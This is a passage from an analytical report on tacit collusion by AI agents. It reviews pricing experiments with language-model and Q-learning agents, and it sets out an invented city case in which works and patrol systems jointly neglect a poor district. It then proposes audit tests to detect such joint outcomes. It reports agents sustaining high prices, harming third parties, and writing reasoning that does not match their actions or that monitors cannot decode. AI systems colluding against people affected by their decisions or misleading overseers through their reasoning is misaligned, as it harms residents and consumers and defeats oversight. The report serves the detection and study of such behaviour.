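In the other markets, the opening prices explain much of the result. Every Gemini firm began at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude firms rarely changed theirs. Prices tended to settle high in markets with two Gemini firms, regardless of the other two firms. In the market with one firm of each kind, the three non-Gemini firms pulled the price down. These explanations are tentative, because no difference between a mixed pair and its unmixed counterparts remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons.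 The low profit in the market with one firm of each kind did remain significant on one of the two tests.

In Lee's experiments, prices lasted once they had settled. Lee did not end runs early, and a pilot with 300 rounds gave similar results. Keppo and colleagues stopped a run once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, so their results don't show how long the high prices would have lasted.

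### Do the agents punish price cuts?

These prices are not evidence that anyone was enforcing them. Lee found that after the first 30 rounds, Gemini firms that were undercut lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, compared with 18% for Claude firms and 31% for DeepSeek firms. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, the DeepSeek firms charged about six cents less and earned more for the rest of the game, which a cartel that punished undercutting would not have allowed.

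Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market and its agents, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compared the other agent's behaviour in the copy and the original. Both used the same random draws, so differences between them would come mainly from the forced cut. Suppose both agents charge 1.81 and the test forces one down to 1.63. If the other also charges 1.63 in the next round, it has matched the cut in full.

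Even a firm that cares only about its current profit lowers its price when a rival does, by 29% to 44% of the rival's cut in this market. A response counts as enforcement only if it is larger than that and the rival's cut is unprofitable. The test worked on agents known to punish. Q-learning programs lowered their prices by 1.3 times the forced cut, and a language model instructed to punish lowered its price by 1.7 times the forced cut.

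Of the nine language-model pricing agents that Tran and Yu tested without such instructions or extra training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Most of the others followed rules that depended little on the market. When Tran and Yu multiplied the currency unit by ten, which should not affect a strategic seller, six of seven agents' prices moved relative to the competitive and monopoly levels. Qwen3-8B's went from far above the monopoly level to almost exactly at it.

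Tran and Yu also trained small models by reinforcement learning, which makes a reply more likely if it led to higher rewards than the alternatives. What the models learned depended on the opponent. Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself, learned a fixed markup close to the competitive level and ignored its rival's price. Against a scripted rival that always copied its last price, it learned to keep its own price high, since the rival would match any cut. But it did not learn to punish cuts itself. When Tran and Yu paired two copies of the model trained against the scripted rival, a 10% price cut went unpunished and gained the copy that made it 39% of a round's competitive profit.

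A third version trained against a scripted opponent that often undercut the monopoly price. It learned to match the cuts, and two copies of it could then enforce high prices against each other. In the run that Tran and Yu describe most fully, a 10% price cut cost the agent that made it 18% of a round's competitive profit. Only four of nine training runs produced pairs that enforced high prices, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

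The deterred pair and the enforcing pair both charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so an auditor who saw only prices and profits could not have told them apart. The enforcing pair also shows how collusion could appear by accident. The model learned in training to cope with a cheating rival, and the same behavior sustained high prices when it played against a copy of itself.

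A full price war would have deterred the cheat and earned more than matching its cuts, but the models did not discover this. In about 40,000 responses to cheating, they tried a price war between 5 and 23 times per training run. When Tran and Yu inserted price wars into the training, the models learned to use them, but mostly in situations like those where they had been inserted. Q-learning programs discovered the strategy in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience. Language models start with more knowledge than Q-learning programs, but they may never try a strategy to which they assign a low probability.

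The models Tran and Yu trained themselves had at most 4 billion parameters. Their tests forced deviations that lasted only one round, so they could have missed an agent that punished only persistent undercutting. They stress that their findings do not rule out collusion by language-model agents.

### How far to trust what the agents write

Unlike Q-learning programs, language-model agents write out reasons for their prices, and these reasons often sound like collusion. An agent in Keppo and colleagues' study explained a price as a way to avoid "a potential price war". Fish and colleagues found similar concerns in GPT-4's plans.

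According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues also reran games from a chosen point and compared the new prices with the original ones. Tran and Yu describe this as resetting agents with plans the researchers had inserted. This gives better evidence than reading the plans does, because it can show whether the text affects the price. But a plan that mentions retaliation can make an agent less willing to cut prices even if its rival would never retaliate.

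Part of Fish and colleagues' evidence for actual retaliation was a correlation between a firm's price and its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same kind of correlation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, when they told it that only the current round counted. An agent with that instruction has no reason to punish, so the correlation alone can't establish punishment.

Several results show a mismatch between what agents say and what they do. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. Open models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses, but their reactions to forced price cuts were not punishments. When Tran and Yu let agents in a simulated financial market send one message per round, about four-fifths of the messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and no agent responded when another broke the pattern.

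The text can also be wrong about the agents' own interests. In 4 of Lee's 20 all-Gemini runs, the firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, they called this a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had reason to leave.

Harmless-looking text is little reassurance either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that its researchers could steer agents' reasoning towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and that another language model could not tell from the reasoning which way they had steered it. Written reasoning can suggest what to test, such as whether an agent would really respond to a price cut, but it can't replace the test.

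### Do simple games exaggerate the risk?

A sceptic can argue that these results come from the games more than from the agents. Real sellers have different costs and face uncertain demand, new competitors and regulators. An agent told to maximise profit against the same few rivals for hundreds of rounds is likely to think about repeated games. It may be solving a familiar exercise and have no general tendency to collude.

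*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* sets out this objection and gives three replies. First, the same objection would apply to any simulation. Second, nobody knows the demand function in real markets, so nobody can measure exactly how far profits exceed the competitive level. Third, simple games may understate the risk, because real markets often have stable competitors and predictable seasons, which help people collude.

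The second reply is right that simulations allow measurements that real markets don't, but field evidence is still possible. The German petrol study estimated how pricing software affected margins without knowing the full demand function. The third reply is doubtful for language-model agents. Real markets contain the differences in patience and data that lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, although they may be more predictable in other ways. The effect of changing the currency unit also supports the sceptic, since an agent whose apparent collusion depends on the size of the numbers in its prompt may behave differently in other settings.

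The objection is weaker against the claim that language-model agents can produce harmful prices without messages or instructions to collude, because different research teams have found this with different models. How often it would happen outside a game is unknown.

### Experiments outside pricing

Huang and colleagues also tested three agents, A, B and C, that competed for one graphics processor (a chip used to run AI models). Each agent had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. The processor cost five times as much after the first 20 hours. The agents took turns in a queue, and an agent that finished a stage could use a "guarantee" to move another agent to the front.

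In four of six trials, A used the guarantee after its first stage, always choosing C over B. C chose A in return in four trials. When guarantees were free, A and C tended to take turns until both had finished, which used up all 20 cheap hours and left B unable to complete its job. Charging $80 per guarantee ended the turn-taking early.

This is closer to mutual accommodation at a third party's expense than anything in the message-based pricing game. The agents' notes mentioned forming an alliance, but the rules pushed them towards it. If nobody had used a guarantee, each agent would have finished its first stage after 18 hours, with too little time left at the lower price for a second stage and too little money to pay the higher price. Two agents could finish only by jumping the queue. Huang and colleagues also did not test whether C would have withheld its favour if A had not helped it first.

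In another of their experiments, three agents had five rounds to divide up the three steps of a project. The agents were told that the project would fail if any step had no agent. When two of the steps paid very little for the time they took, all three runs failed, even though the agents could hear one another's statements. This is closer to the failure to cooperate in the invented city than to collusion, since nothing suggests that the agents kept the pattern going by threatening to react.

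Tran and Yu report that researchers have also tested whether groups of language-model agents preserve or exhaust a shared resource. The agents in the experiments described here did not run a public service or work in separate agencies with different scores.

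## Whether a works system and a patrol system could collude

Nobody appears to have tested whether a works system and a patrol system could collude, so this section relies on analysis. All the scores used here are invented.

### What each system could gain from the other

The two systems gain from cooperating at H's expense only if each one's score improves when the other treats H badly. When few crews go to H, officers may have more to record there, such as abandoned cars or drinking on vacant lots, so the patrol system might find more incidents per hour. The invented scores in the earlier table were based on the opposite assumption, that officers find fewer incidents on dark streets. The New York lighting experiment, in which arrests fell in the better-lit developments, fits the new assumption better.

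The works department scores its system on requests closed per crew hour. Suppose crews have 100 hours a week and must handle requests from H first. These take an hour each because the streets are in bad condition, while requests from elsewhere take 15 minutes. If H sends 40 requests, crews close those 40 and 240 others, or 2.8 an hour. Now suppose heavy policing makes people in H less willing to contact the city, and H sends only 20. Crews close those 20 and 320 others, or 3.4 an hour. The score rises by about a fifth, although H has as many broken lights as before.

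Both gains would harm the residents of H. They would live with worse streets and more stops for minor offences, while the city's records would show a smaller backlog.

The assumption about requests may well be wrong. A think-tank brief from the Center for American Progress (2019) cites research in which people were less likely to call 311 if they lived where more police stops involved force. According to UMass Amherst, a study by Kelsey Shoub and Cody Drolc found that 311 requests fell in Los Angeles communities after a police killing. But these findings concern force and killings, not patrol hours. Lerman and Weaver compared 311 calls with more than a million police stops and found more calls from neighbourhoods with more stops, but fewer where many stops involved searches or force, especially if no arrest followed.

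A randomised experiment is consistent with the overall result on stops. In 2009, the sheriff's department in Jacksonville, Florida, identified 83 hotspots of violent crime and randomly chose which would get extra patrols. In some of the chosen hotspots, officers made many more stops and arrests. In others, they avoided enforcement where they could and worked with other city agencies to improve infrastructure. *Can Policing Increase Participation?* (Naftel, 2025) found that both approaches raised turnout in later elections by about 3 percentage points. Voting is different from reporting a broken light, but the result is some evidence against assuming that more patrols reduce requests from a district. The patrol system in the example assigns hours and leaves tactics to officers, so it might not reduce requests at all.

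Neglect might not help the patrol system either. Vital City reports that Buffalo residents near properties that had received a Clean Sweep visit were 42% more likely to call 911 about drug crimes over the next six months than residents near similar properties. They were also 9% more likely to make 311 requests. If good service encourages people to report crime, neglect could leave the police with fewer leads.

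If either assumption fails, one of the systems gains nothing from how the other treats H, so the two have no shared advantage to protect by colluding. The examples below take both assumptions as given.

### Separate incentives, lock-in and mutual restraint

Suppose each system has two options in each round. The works system can provide ordinary repairs or few repairs in H, and the patrol system can provide ordinary or heavy patrols. The harmful pattern is few repairs with heavy patrols. In the table, the works system's score comes first and the patrol system's second. Both scores are in points so that they are comparable.

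| What H receives | Separate incentives | Lock-in | Mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repairs, ordinary patrols | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Few repairs, ordinary patrols | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 4 |
| Ordinary repairs, heavy patrols | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Few repairs, heavy patrols | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

Ordinary service gives each system 2 points in all three columns, and the harmful pattern gives each 3. The columns differ only in what happens when one system changes its behaviour alone.

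With separate incentives, each system scores higher by treating H badly, whatever the other does. Cutting repairs raises the works score from 2 to 2.5 if patrols are ordinary, and from 2.5 to 3 if they are heavy. Heavy patrols likewise raise the patrol system's score whether or not repairs are cut. Neither system needs a memory or has to react to the other. Each would treat H this way even if the other did not exist, so the combined harm to H's residents comes from two badly chosen scores.

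In the lock-in column, making few repairs is the works system's better choice only if heavy patrols are keeping requests down, and patrolling heavily is the patrol system's better choice only if the streets are neglected. Ordinary service and the harmful pattern are therefore both equilibria, and which one the city ends up with depends on its history.

Suppose that each system looks at the past twelve months and picks the option that would do best if the other system kept behaving as it had on average. If patrols were heavy in a share q of those months, making few repairs would score 3q + (1 − q) on average, and making ordinary repairs would score q + 2(1 − q). Making few repairs scores higher if q is more than one-third, which means that patrols were heavy in at least five of the twelve months. The patrol system's calculation is the same.

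Suppose a staff shortage leaves H with few repairs for five months. In month 6, the crews return, but the patrol system's records show five bad months out of twelve, so it switches to heavy patrols. By month 11, the works system's records show five months of heavy patrols, so it cuts repairs. After that, neither system has any reason to change back. If the shortage had lasted four months, both would have continued with ordinary service. The systems have made a temporary problem permanent, but this is not collusion, because neither could gain even briefly by breaking the pattern.

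Mutual restraint is different because each system gives something up to keep the pattern going. After months of neglect, H might have whole streets of dead lamps that a crew could fix quickly. Sending crews there would raise the works score to 4 for a month, but it would also leave officers with little to find, and the patrol score would drop to 1. The patrol system would then move its extra hours elsewhere, residents would start filing requests again, and both systems would go back to scoring 2.

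The patrol system faces a similar choice. It could move its extra hours to a busy nightlife district for a month and score 4. Requests from H would recover, the works score would fall to 1, and the works system would respond by sending crews to H. Once the crews repaired the streets, the patrol system would lose its easy finds there.

Under the discount-factor condition for cooperation, the pattern can last only if δ is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 1/2. If δ is 0.9, keeping to the pattern forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30 points, and breaking it is worth 4 + 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9), or 22 points. If δ is 0.4, keeping to it is worth 5 points and breaking it about 5.3, so each system would break it.

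Mutual restraint is the only one of the three cases that is tacit collusion in the strict sense, and the only one in which short-sightedness protects H. A system that optimizes only for the current month always does better with ordinary service, scoring 4 rather than 3 if the other system keeps to the pattern and 2 rather than 1 if it does not.

### Would real systems meet the conditions?

Calvano's pricing programs received each other's exact price after every round. The city's two systems would have much less information, because neither receives the other's schedule. The patrol system would detect only a change in what officers recorded in H, and bad weather or a school holiday could cause a similar change.

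The systems must be more patient to sustain collusion when they are worse at detecting each other's deviations. By the formula Keppo and colleagues use for imperfect detection, the threshold for δ in this example is 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the chance that a system detects the other's deviation. δ must be at least 0.67 if a system detects half of the other's deviations, and at least 0.91 if it detects one in ten.

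Slow reactions have the same effect. If rounds last a month and each system takes three months to respond, δ must be at least 0.79. If each takes a year, δ must be at least 0.94.

Many systems would fail a more basic test because they give no weight to the future. For example, a police department might retrain a predictor once a year to fit the previous year's records as closely as possible. No step in that training compares a gain this year with a loss next year, so δ is in effect 0. The same is true of a scheduling program that finds the best crew plan for the coming week, however sophisticated the program. Such systems could still produce the harmful pattern through separate incentives or lock-in.

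A system that acts continuously and is scored on long-run results could be different. A monthly δ of 1/2 doesn't require much patience, since it makes a point six months away worth 1/64 of a point now. Any system that plans a few months ahead would meet that threshold. How a department measures long-run results also matters. If the score is a total for the calendar year, a system that breaks the pattern in December has no later months in which to lose points. A system that foresees the December break has no reason to hold back in November either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month back to January. A rolling average has no final month, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

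It may be hard to tell how much weight a language-model agent gives to the future, because its instructions may barely cover this. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for Australia's industry department, describes a gap between what an organisation specifies and what its agent does at runtime. An agent may not follow the organisation's standards of conduct unless someone tells it about them. A works agent instructed to "improve closure rates over the long term" might therefore treat silence from H as a success.

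Each system must also be able to make the other worse off. In the example, each system punishes a deviation simply by returning to ordinary service, which is its best response at that point. But the city might not give the systems enough freedom to do this. If a union agreement fixes patrol hours by district, the patrol system can't withdraw patrols when crews return to H. And if patrols don't affect requests, withdrawing them would not hurt the works system.

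Finally, the systems need enough rounds to learn the pattern. At one round a day, Calvano's programs would have needed more than 2,300 years, and the quicker language-model agents would have needed a month or two. At one round a month, those agents would have needed several years.

| Kind of system | Weight on later rounds | Patterns it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor that staff retrain once a year | None | Separate incentives, lock-in |
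| Program that plans each week separately | None | Separate incentives, lock-in |
| Reinforcement learner with a long-run score | Set by its designers | All three, given enough rounds |
| Language-model agent with a record of past results | Depends on its instructions and model | Possibly all three |

The third and fourth rows are extrapolations from market experiments. Most of the AI deployments that cities have described are closer to the first two rows or only advise staff. On this evidence, separate incentives and lock-in explain a harmful pattern in H more plausibly than tacit collusion does.

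### The closest case in markets

Most research on learned collusion is about rivals that all set the same thing, usually a price, but a works system and a patrol system have different jobs. The nearest equivalent is in Affonso (2026), *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, which simulates an online shopping platform and six sellers. "Vertical" means that the parties are at different levels of a supply chain, unlike competing sellers.

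An AI shopping agent chooses products for consumers based on quality and price, but it also favours products near the top of the list and those with cleverly worded descriptions. The platform decides whether to rank products by quality, by how much sellers pay for prominence, or by a mixture. Sellers decide how much to pay and how aggressively to tune their descriptions. The platform and the sellers use Q-learning, while the shopping agent follows a fixed formula based on published measurements of language models' biases.

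Affonso ran each condition 100 times for 20,000 rounds and measured how much consumers gained from their purchases (quality minus price). Consumers gained 37.1% less than in a fair market when the platform and sellers both learned, and 27.0% less when only the platform learned. When only the sellers learned, consumers gained 9.6% more, because the better sellers had more to spend on their descriptions and the platform was still ranking by quality. Adding the two separate effects gives a loss of 17.4%, less than half the loss when both learned.

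The comparison with platform-only learning is doubtful. By the paper's formula, the platform's revenue is proportional to the winning seller's bid, and every seller bids zero when only the platform learns. The platform would earn nothing whatever it did, so it had nothing to learn from. The 27.0% loss may therefore come from arbitrary rankings instead of learned exploitation. This doesn't affect the 37.1% figure, but it weakens the claim that the combined harm exceeds the sum of its parts.

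Affonso writes that the platform and sellers face "no temptation to defect", and that neither observes the other's strategy or reacts to it. But the learners in the simulation all receive a rough average of recent bids and description tuning. The harm doesn't seem to depend on this information. Affonso also tried three simpler methods that track only how well each option has done so far and give no weight to future rounds, and consumers still gained 28% to 31% less than in the fair market.

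Learners that ignore the future can't sustain mutual restraint, so vertical tacit collusion is closer to parties following separate incentives than to collusion in the strict sense. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless discusses it as an extension of the research on algorithmic collusion. The sellers' total profit fell by 21.5% because they spent so much competing for prominence.

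Affonso's work still suggests that parties with different roles in a city can do serious harm together without having a cartel's usual problem of stopping members from cheating. The works system can't assign officers and the patrol system can't assign crews, so they aren't competing to do the same thing. Each may simply take advantage of the conditions the other creates.

Second, the harm may depend on one party more than the other. When Affonso fixed the platform's ranking rule and let the sellers learn, consumers gained 7% to 9% more than in the fair market as long as quality counted for at least a third of the ranking. When only payments counted, they lost 69%. Affonso did not test quality weights between zero and a third. In the invented city, the patrol system might play the platform's role. If patrols stayed ordinary, residents would keep reporting broken lights and their requests would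 bring the crews back, a check that heavy patrols would remove.

The harm also depended on the shopping agent's biases, and it disappeared when Affonso removed them. The city's equivalent weakness is that both systems rely on records that miss some of H's problems. If the works department scored its system on an independent survey of the streets, a drop in requests would no longer improve the score.

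### Staff, budgets and conflicting aims

In a real city, unlike in a simulation, officials can overrule both systems. A sergeant might refuse to send even more officers to H, or a works manager might drive through the district and see the dark streets.

Affonso tested something similar by letting consumers ignore the shopping agent and choose the best product themselves. When they did so half the time, they still lost 15.1%. At 10% to 20% of the time, which Affonso considers more realistic, the harm fell by only 9% to 20%. The test favored human oversight, because the consumers always knew which product was best. A dispatcher who sees only that H has few requests, by contrast, has no reason to object to sending few crews there.

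Overrides would make mutual restraint harder to sustain. Suppose that each month there is a probability h that a manager notices the pattern and ends it for good. Keeping to the pattern is then worthwhile only if δ(1 − h) is at least 1/2. With δ at 0.9, this condition holds for h up to about 44%. With h at 10%, the pattern would last ten months on average. Occasional intervention would therefore end the harm sooner, but it would not remove the incentive that caused it.

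Managers may also have little reason to look for collusion. Reid and colleagues point out that, unlike most failures of AI agents, collusion usually benefits the organisation that deploys the agent and harms others. In the invented city, both departments' scores would rise. Nobody in either department would see the whole pattern unless someone compared crew hours with patrol hours.

Another objection is that the council sets the budget for crews and officers, which no learned system can change by itself. But the harmful pattern requires only a different division of the same hours among districts. The council could prevent it by fixing each district's share, though this would leave the systems with little to do. Elections may correct it more slowly. If extra patrols raise turnout, as they did in Jacksonville, the people of H might gain some influence over the councillors who oversee both departments,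 but they would first have to know that the neglect was a choice the city could reverse.

Police chiefs generally want less crime and working street lights, and works managers want to fix the lights, which is also a good reason to doubt that the departments would ever agree to neglect H. It is a weaker reason to doubt that their systems would collude, because a system responds to its score and not to its department's mission. If dark streets led to more crime, a patrol system scored on finding incidents would gain, but one scored on reducing crime would lose points and the shared advantage would disappear.

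Shared performance targets could weaken the protection that conflicting aims provide. New York surveys residents about how well agencies, including the police, respond to 311 requests. Streetsblog NYC's *Data Dumps* (2025) reports that only 23% were satisfied with the police response in the previous year. A mayor might reasonably score both departments on a figure like this to get them to work together.

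Suppose a city receives 1,000 requests, 200 of them from H, and requesters are satisfied 10% of the time in H and 50% elsewhere. Overall satisfaction is 42%. If half the residents of H who would have made requests give up, overall satisfaction rises to about 46%, although nobody has received better service. If the survey covers only people who made requests, both systems score better when residents of H stay silent. A target that also included people who had made no request would not have this flaw.

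Shared targets could also encourage useful cooperation by rewarding the police for reporting broken lights and the works department for fixing them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention work by Idowu and colleagues that lists the difficulty of telling such cooperation from harmful collusion among the open problems in controlling groups of AI agents.

### Changes that would make tacit collusion more likely

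The most important change would be to replace predictors and weekly planners with agents that act continuously and aim for long-run results. A department might do this for good reasons, such as stopping a system from favoring easy jobs while a sewer deteriorates. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which simply giving future rewards more weight helped agents cooperate in social dilemmas, where each party's short-term interest conflicts with the group's. In the mutual-restraint example, the same change helps the two systems cooperate against H.

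If faster updates let both agencies' systems react to each other within a month instead of a year, the monthly δ needed to sustain the pattern would fall from 0.94 to 0.5. The systems would also have more rounds in which to learn.

A shared data platform could let each system see the other's assignments directly, making deviations easy to detect. Keppo and colleagues note that the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose pricing algorithms used competitors' nonpublic information, rested on the theory that shared data makes it easier for companies to coordinate.

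Buying both systems from one vendor could remove other differences that may protect against collusion. Keppo and colleagues suggest that firms with different data infrastructure, vendors or access to information may be less prone to tacit collusion, and that a mix of long and short time horizons may also help. A city that buys the systems separately gets some of this diversity by accident, but a single contract might give both systems the same data, planning period and update schedule. Diversity may not be enough to prevent collusion, since differences between agents weakened coordination in the pricing experiments but did not always end it.

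A vendor might also train the two systems together in a simulated copy of the city before installing them. This could help the vendor find bad interactions, but it would also let the systems go through millions of rounds. If the vendor rewarded each system only for its own score, both could learn to hold back in H before they were installed.

Giving the systems more freedom to act would also make collusion easier. Minimum repair standards and limits on patrol hours restrict how much each system can gain from neglecting H or lose when the other reacts. If the city relaxed them and let both systems move crews and officers without approval, it would remove the delays that slow reactions and the overrides that interrupt a pattern. Any one of these changes might have little effect, but several together would bring the city much closer to the conditions under which learning programs have colluded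 in markets.

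## How joint outcomes could be detected

In the invented city, neither the works department nor the police department could detect a joint outcome from its own records, because each knows where its own staff went but not where the other's did. An auditor would need crew hours and officer hours for the same areas and weeks. Totals by area would be enough, so nobody would have to link files on individual residents the way SyRI did.

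Even with both sets of records, a correlation between the systems' decisions would not prove coordination. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid correlated prices. Hotels in a business district all face more demand during the week, so each has reason to charge more then, whether or not it watches the others.

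To find out what links the two systems, someone has to change something and observe the result. Suppose H receives few repairs and heavy patrols. The table shows the expected results of four tests if this pattern comes from a common cause or from one of the three cases in the earlier table of scores. Lock-in arises from cross-effects, and mutual restraint is tacit collusion in the strict sense.

| Test | Common cause | Separate incentives | Lock-in | Mutual restraint |
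|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the patrol system | Repairs stay low | Repairs stay low | Repairs recover | Repairs recover |
| Hold repairs low and retrain the patrol system | Patrols stay heavy | Patrols stay heavy | Patrols stay heavy | Patrols fall |
| Correct the shared data | Pattern ends | Pattern continues | Pattern continues | Pattern continues |
| Check whether the works system passed up a better monthly score | Depends on the error | No | No | Yes |

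### Switching each system on and off

The most direct experiment assigns neighbourhoods at random to four groups. One group gets both systems, one gets only the works system, and one gets only the patrol system. In the last, staff assign hours as they did before either system arrived. Independent surveyors then count the unrepaired faults per kilometre of street in the poor neighbourhoods of each group. Suppose they exceed the city average by these amounts:

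| | Patrol system off | Patrol system on |
|---|---|---|
| Works system off | 10 | 13 |
| Works system on | 12 | 22 |

The works system alone raises the number of faults from 10 to 12, and the patrol system alone raises it from 10 to 13. If their effects simply added up, there would be 15 faults with both running. There are 22, so the interaction is 22 − 12 − 13 + 10 = 7. A city that tested each system alone and investigated only those that added 5 or more faults would approve both, although together they add 12.

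An interaction does not prove that the systems influence each other, because damage might multiply where both services fail even if each system would have assigned the same hours without the other. The experimenters should therefore compare hours as well as faults. If crew hours depend on whether the patrol system is on, the works system is responding to it in some way.

Interactions also take a lot of data to measure, because the estimate combines the random errors of four averages. If the fault count varies between similar neighbourhoods with a standard deviation of 10, the city would need 64 poor neighbourhoods in each of the four groups, or 256 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 7 at the usual 5% significance level. It would need only 64 in total to detect an equally large effect of one system, averaged over whether the other is on or off.

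Bogotá has run a trial with this design, though it tested extra services rather than learning systems. In 2016, the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, more municipal services, both or neither (Blattman, Green and colleagues, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, 2021). The municipal services were clean-up and lighting, according to a 2017 draft of the study. Even at this scale, the estimated direct effects were modest and imprecise. Blattman and colleagues reported in 2019 that crime, especially property crime, had moved to nearby streets, and that they could rule out a total reduction of more than 2–3%.

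If a trial displaces crime from a treated street to an untreated one next to it, comparing the two streets exaggerates the benefit. Nearby streets also don't divide into neat groups, which makes ordinary margins of error unreliable. Blattman and colleagues used randomisation inference, in which researchers redraw the random assignment many times to see how often chance alone would produce a result as large as the real one.

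Changes in one group of neighbourhoods would also affect the others. Crew hours come from a fixed pool, so an hour withdrawn from one neighbourhood goes to another, perhaps in a different group. A model that learned from the whole city would also apply what it learned in one group to the others. To prevent this, the departments would need a separate copy of each system, and a separate pool of hours, for each group that used it.

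The trial would also have to last long enough. In the lock-in example, the works system makes few repairs if patrols were heavy in more than a third of the previous twelve months. After a long period of heavy patrols, it could take eight months of ordinary patrols before repair crews returned. A trial the length of Bogotá's would end before the change was visible.

Residents cannot easily opt out of an experiment on their own streets. A city that already suspects two systems do harm together would struggle to justify introducing both in new neighbourhoods to test this. It could instead withdraw one or both systems from randomly chosen places, keep a minimum level of service everywhere, and stop early if the surveyors found serious harm. A department installing its system gradually could randomise the order in which places receive it, which would provide a comparison without withdrawing anything.

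### Freezing one system

The experiment with four groups can't distinguish lock-in from mutual restraint, because the systems respond to each other in both cases. Holding one system's decisions fixed while the other retrains can show which of the two is happening.

In the mutual-restraint example, the patrol system keeps patrols heavy, scoring 3 instead of 4, only because the crews would return if it reduced patrols. If the works department fixed crew hours at their low level, the crews could not return, and retraining should lead the system to reduce patrols and score 4. Under lock-in, the system would keep patrols heavy even with crew hours fixed, because heavy patrols are already its best choice, scoring 3 instead of 1.

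The department could also fix crew hours at their ordinary level. Heavy patrols would then end if they resulted from lock-in or mutual restraint, but would continue if they resulted from separate incentives, scoring 2.5 instead of 2.

Freezing a system's rule, unlike freezing its hours, still lets the system react. Luo and colleagues froze trained pricing policies and calculated the rival's best reply to each. They classed a policy as able to cooperate without being exploited if both sides then earned a lot, and as exploitable if the rival earned far more. Q-learning could produce policies that still colluded when the rival played its best reply. Policies trained with UCB, a method that favours options whose value is still uncertain, were often exploitable, although they had colluded with their training partners.

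Keppo and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a Q-learning program and found that prices ended closer to the competitive level when the program was frozen than when it kept adapting. This fits the idea that adaptation helps sustain high prices, but the evidence is weak because neither pairing achieved lasting coordination.

### Forcing a deviation

An auditor can also make one system break the pattern once and watch how the other responds, as Calvano and colleagues did with price cuts. In the invented city, the works department would send ordinary crews to H for one month. If patrols in H fell and later became heavy again, the sequence would look like punishment followed by a return to cooperation.

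That sequence can have other causes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes research in which the rival cut its price, prices recovered and the deviation was unprofitable, although the strategies were neither equilibria nor punishment schemes. A systematic test would have to check every deviation that either party could make alone. Researchers have done this for a market with two prices, where a program that remembers one round has 16 possible strategies. With Calvano's 15 prices, the same program has about 10²⁶⁴.

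A real punishment may also be too weak to deter deviations. In about 20% of the simulations in which Frick found profitable deviations, the other program punished them, but not enough to make them unprofitable. Further learning did not make the punishment harsher.

The city case is also harder to test because even a patrol system that considers only the current month has reason to reduce patrols after crews repair H, when there is less to record. Tran and Yu counted a reaction as enforcement only if it was larger than a short-sighted response, so their test would miss this case. The patrol system's response when the crews leave again is more revealing. It could then score 4 with ordinary patrols, but under mutual restraint it returns to heavy patrols and scores 3. Under lock-in, returning to heavy patrols does not lower its score.

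Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) measure such reactions in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*. They separate the rounds that follow cooperation from those that follow a deviation, then compare how often the system takes each action in the two sets. Their measure, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose the patrol system chooses heavy patrols after 90% of months with few repairs and after 30% of months with ordinary repairs, and ordinary patrols otherwise. The probability of each action differs by 0.6 between the two sets, so the distance is half of 0.6 + 0.6, or 0.6.

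Sivachandran and Paleja derive a minimum distance for any punishment scheme that sustains cooperation between two parties:

(1 − δ)Δ / (highest score − lowest score),

where Δ is the total discounted loss from being punished. In the mutual-restraint example, punishment costs one point a month from the next month onwards. With δ at 0.9, Δ is 9. Scores range from 1 to 4, so the distance must be at least 0.1 × 9/3, or 0.3. Mistakes in labelling deviations weaken the signal. If the auditor wrongly labels a share α of each set of rounds, the minimum falls by 2α, so an error rate of 15% would remove it entirely. A large distance does not prove punishment, either, because lock-in could produce one too.

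A negative result is more convincing if the same test has detected collusion elsewhere. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports probing a language-model agent at 48 points and finding no collusion at any of them, whereas the same test did detect collusion by a Q-learning program.

### Erasing memory and hiding information

A system cannot punish a deviation it has no record of. To test for collusion, the city could delete past results from a language-model agent's prompts, or replace H's recent records in the patrol system's data with long-run averages. If the pattern continued after both systems had adjusted, it would probably come from a common cause or separate incentives.

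If erasing the systems' memory ended the pattern, the systems had been responding to each other, but not necessarily strategically, because lock-in also depends on recent records. Erasing memory is therefore most useful alongside a forced deviation, when it can show whether an apparent punishment relied on what the system remembered.

### Three tests in an electricity market

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) combined several of these methods. They simulated four power generators on a network with seven nodes. Each scenario had a fixed demand of between 66 and 96 megawatts, and the generators could supply 157. In each round, the generators submitted bids, and the market operator chose the cheapest supply that met demand without overloading any line. Each node had its own price.

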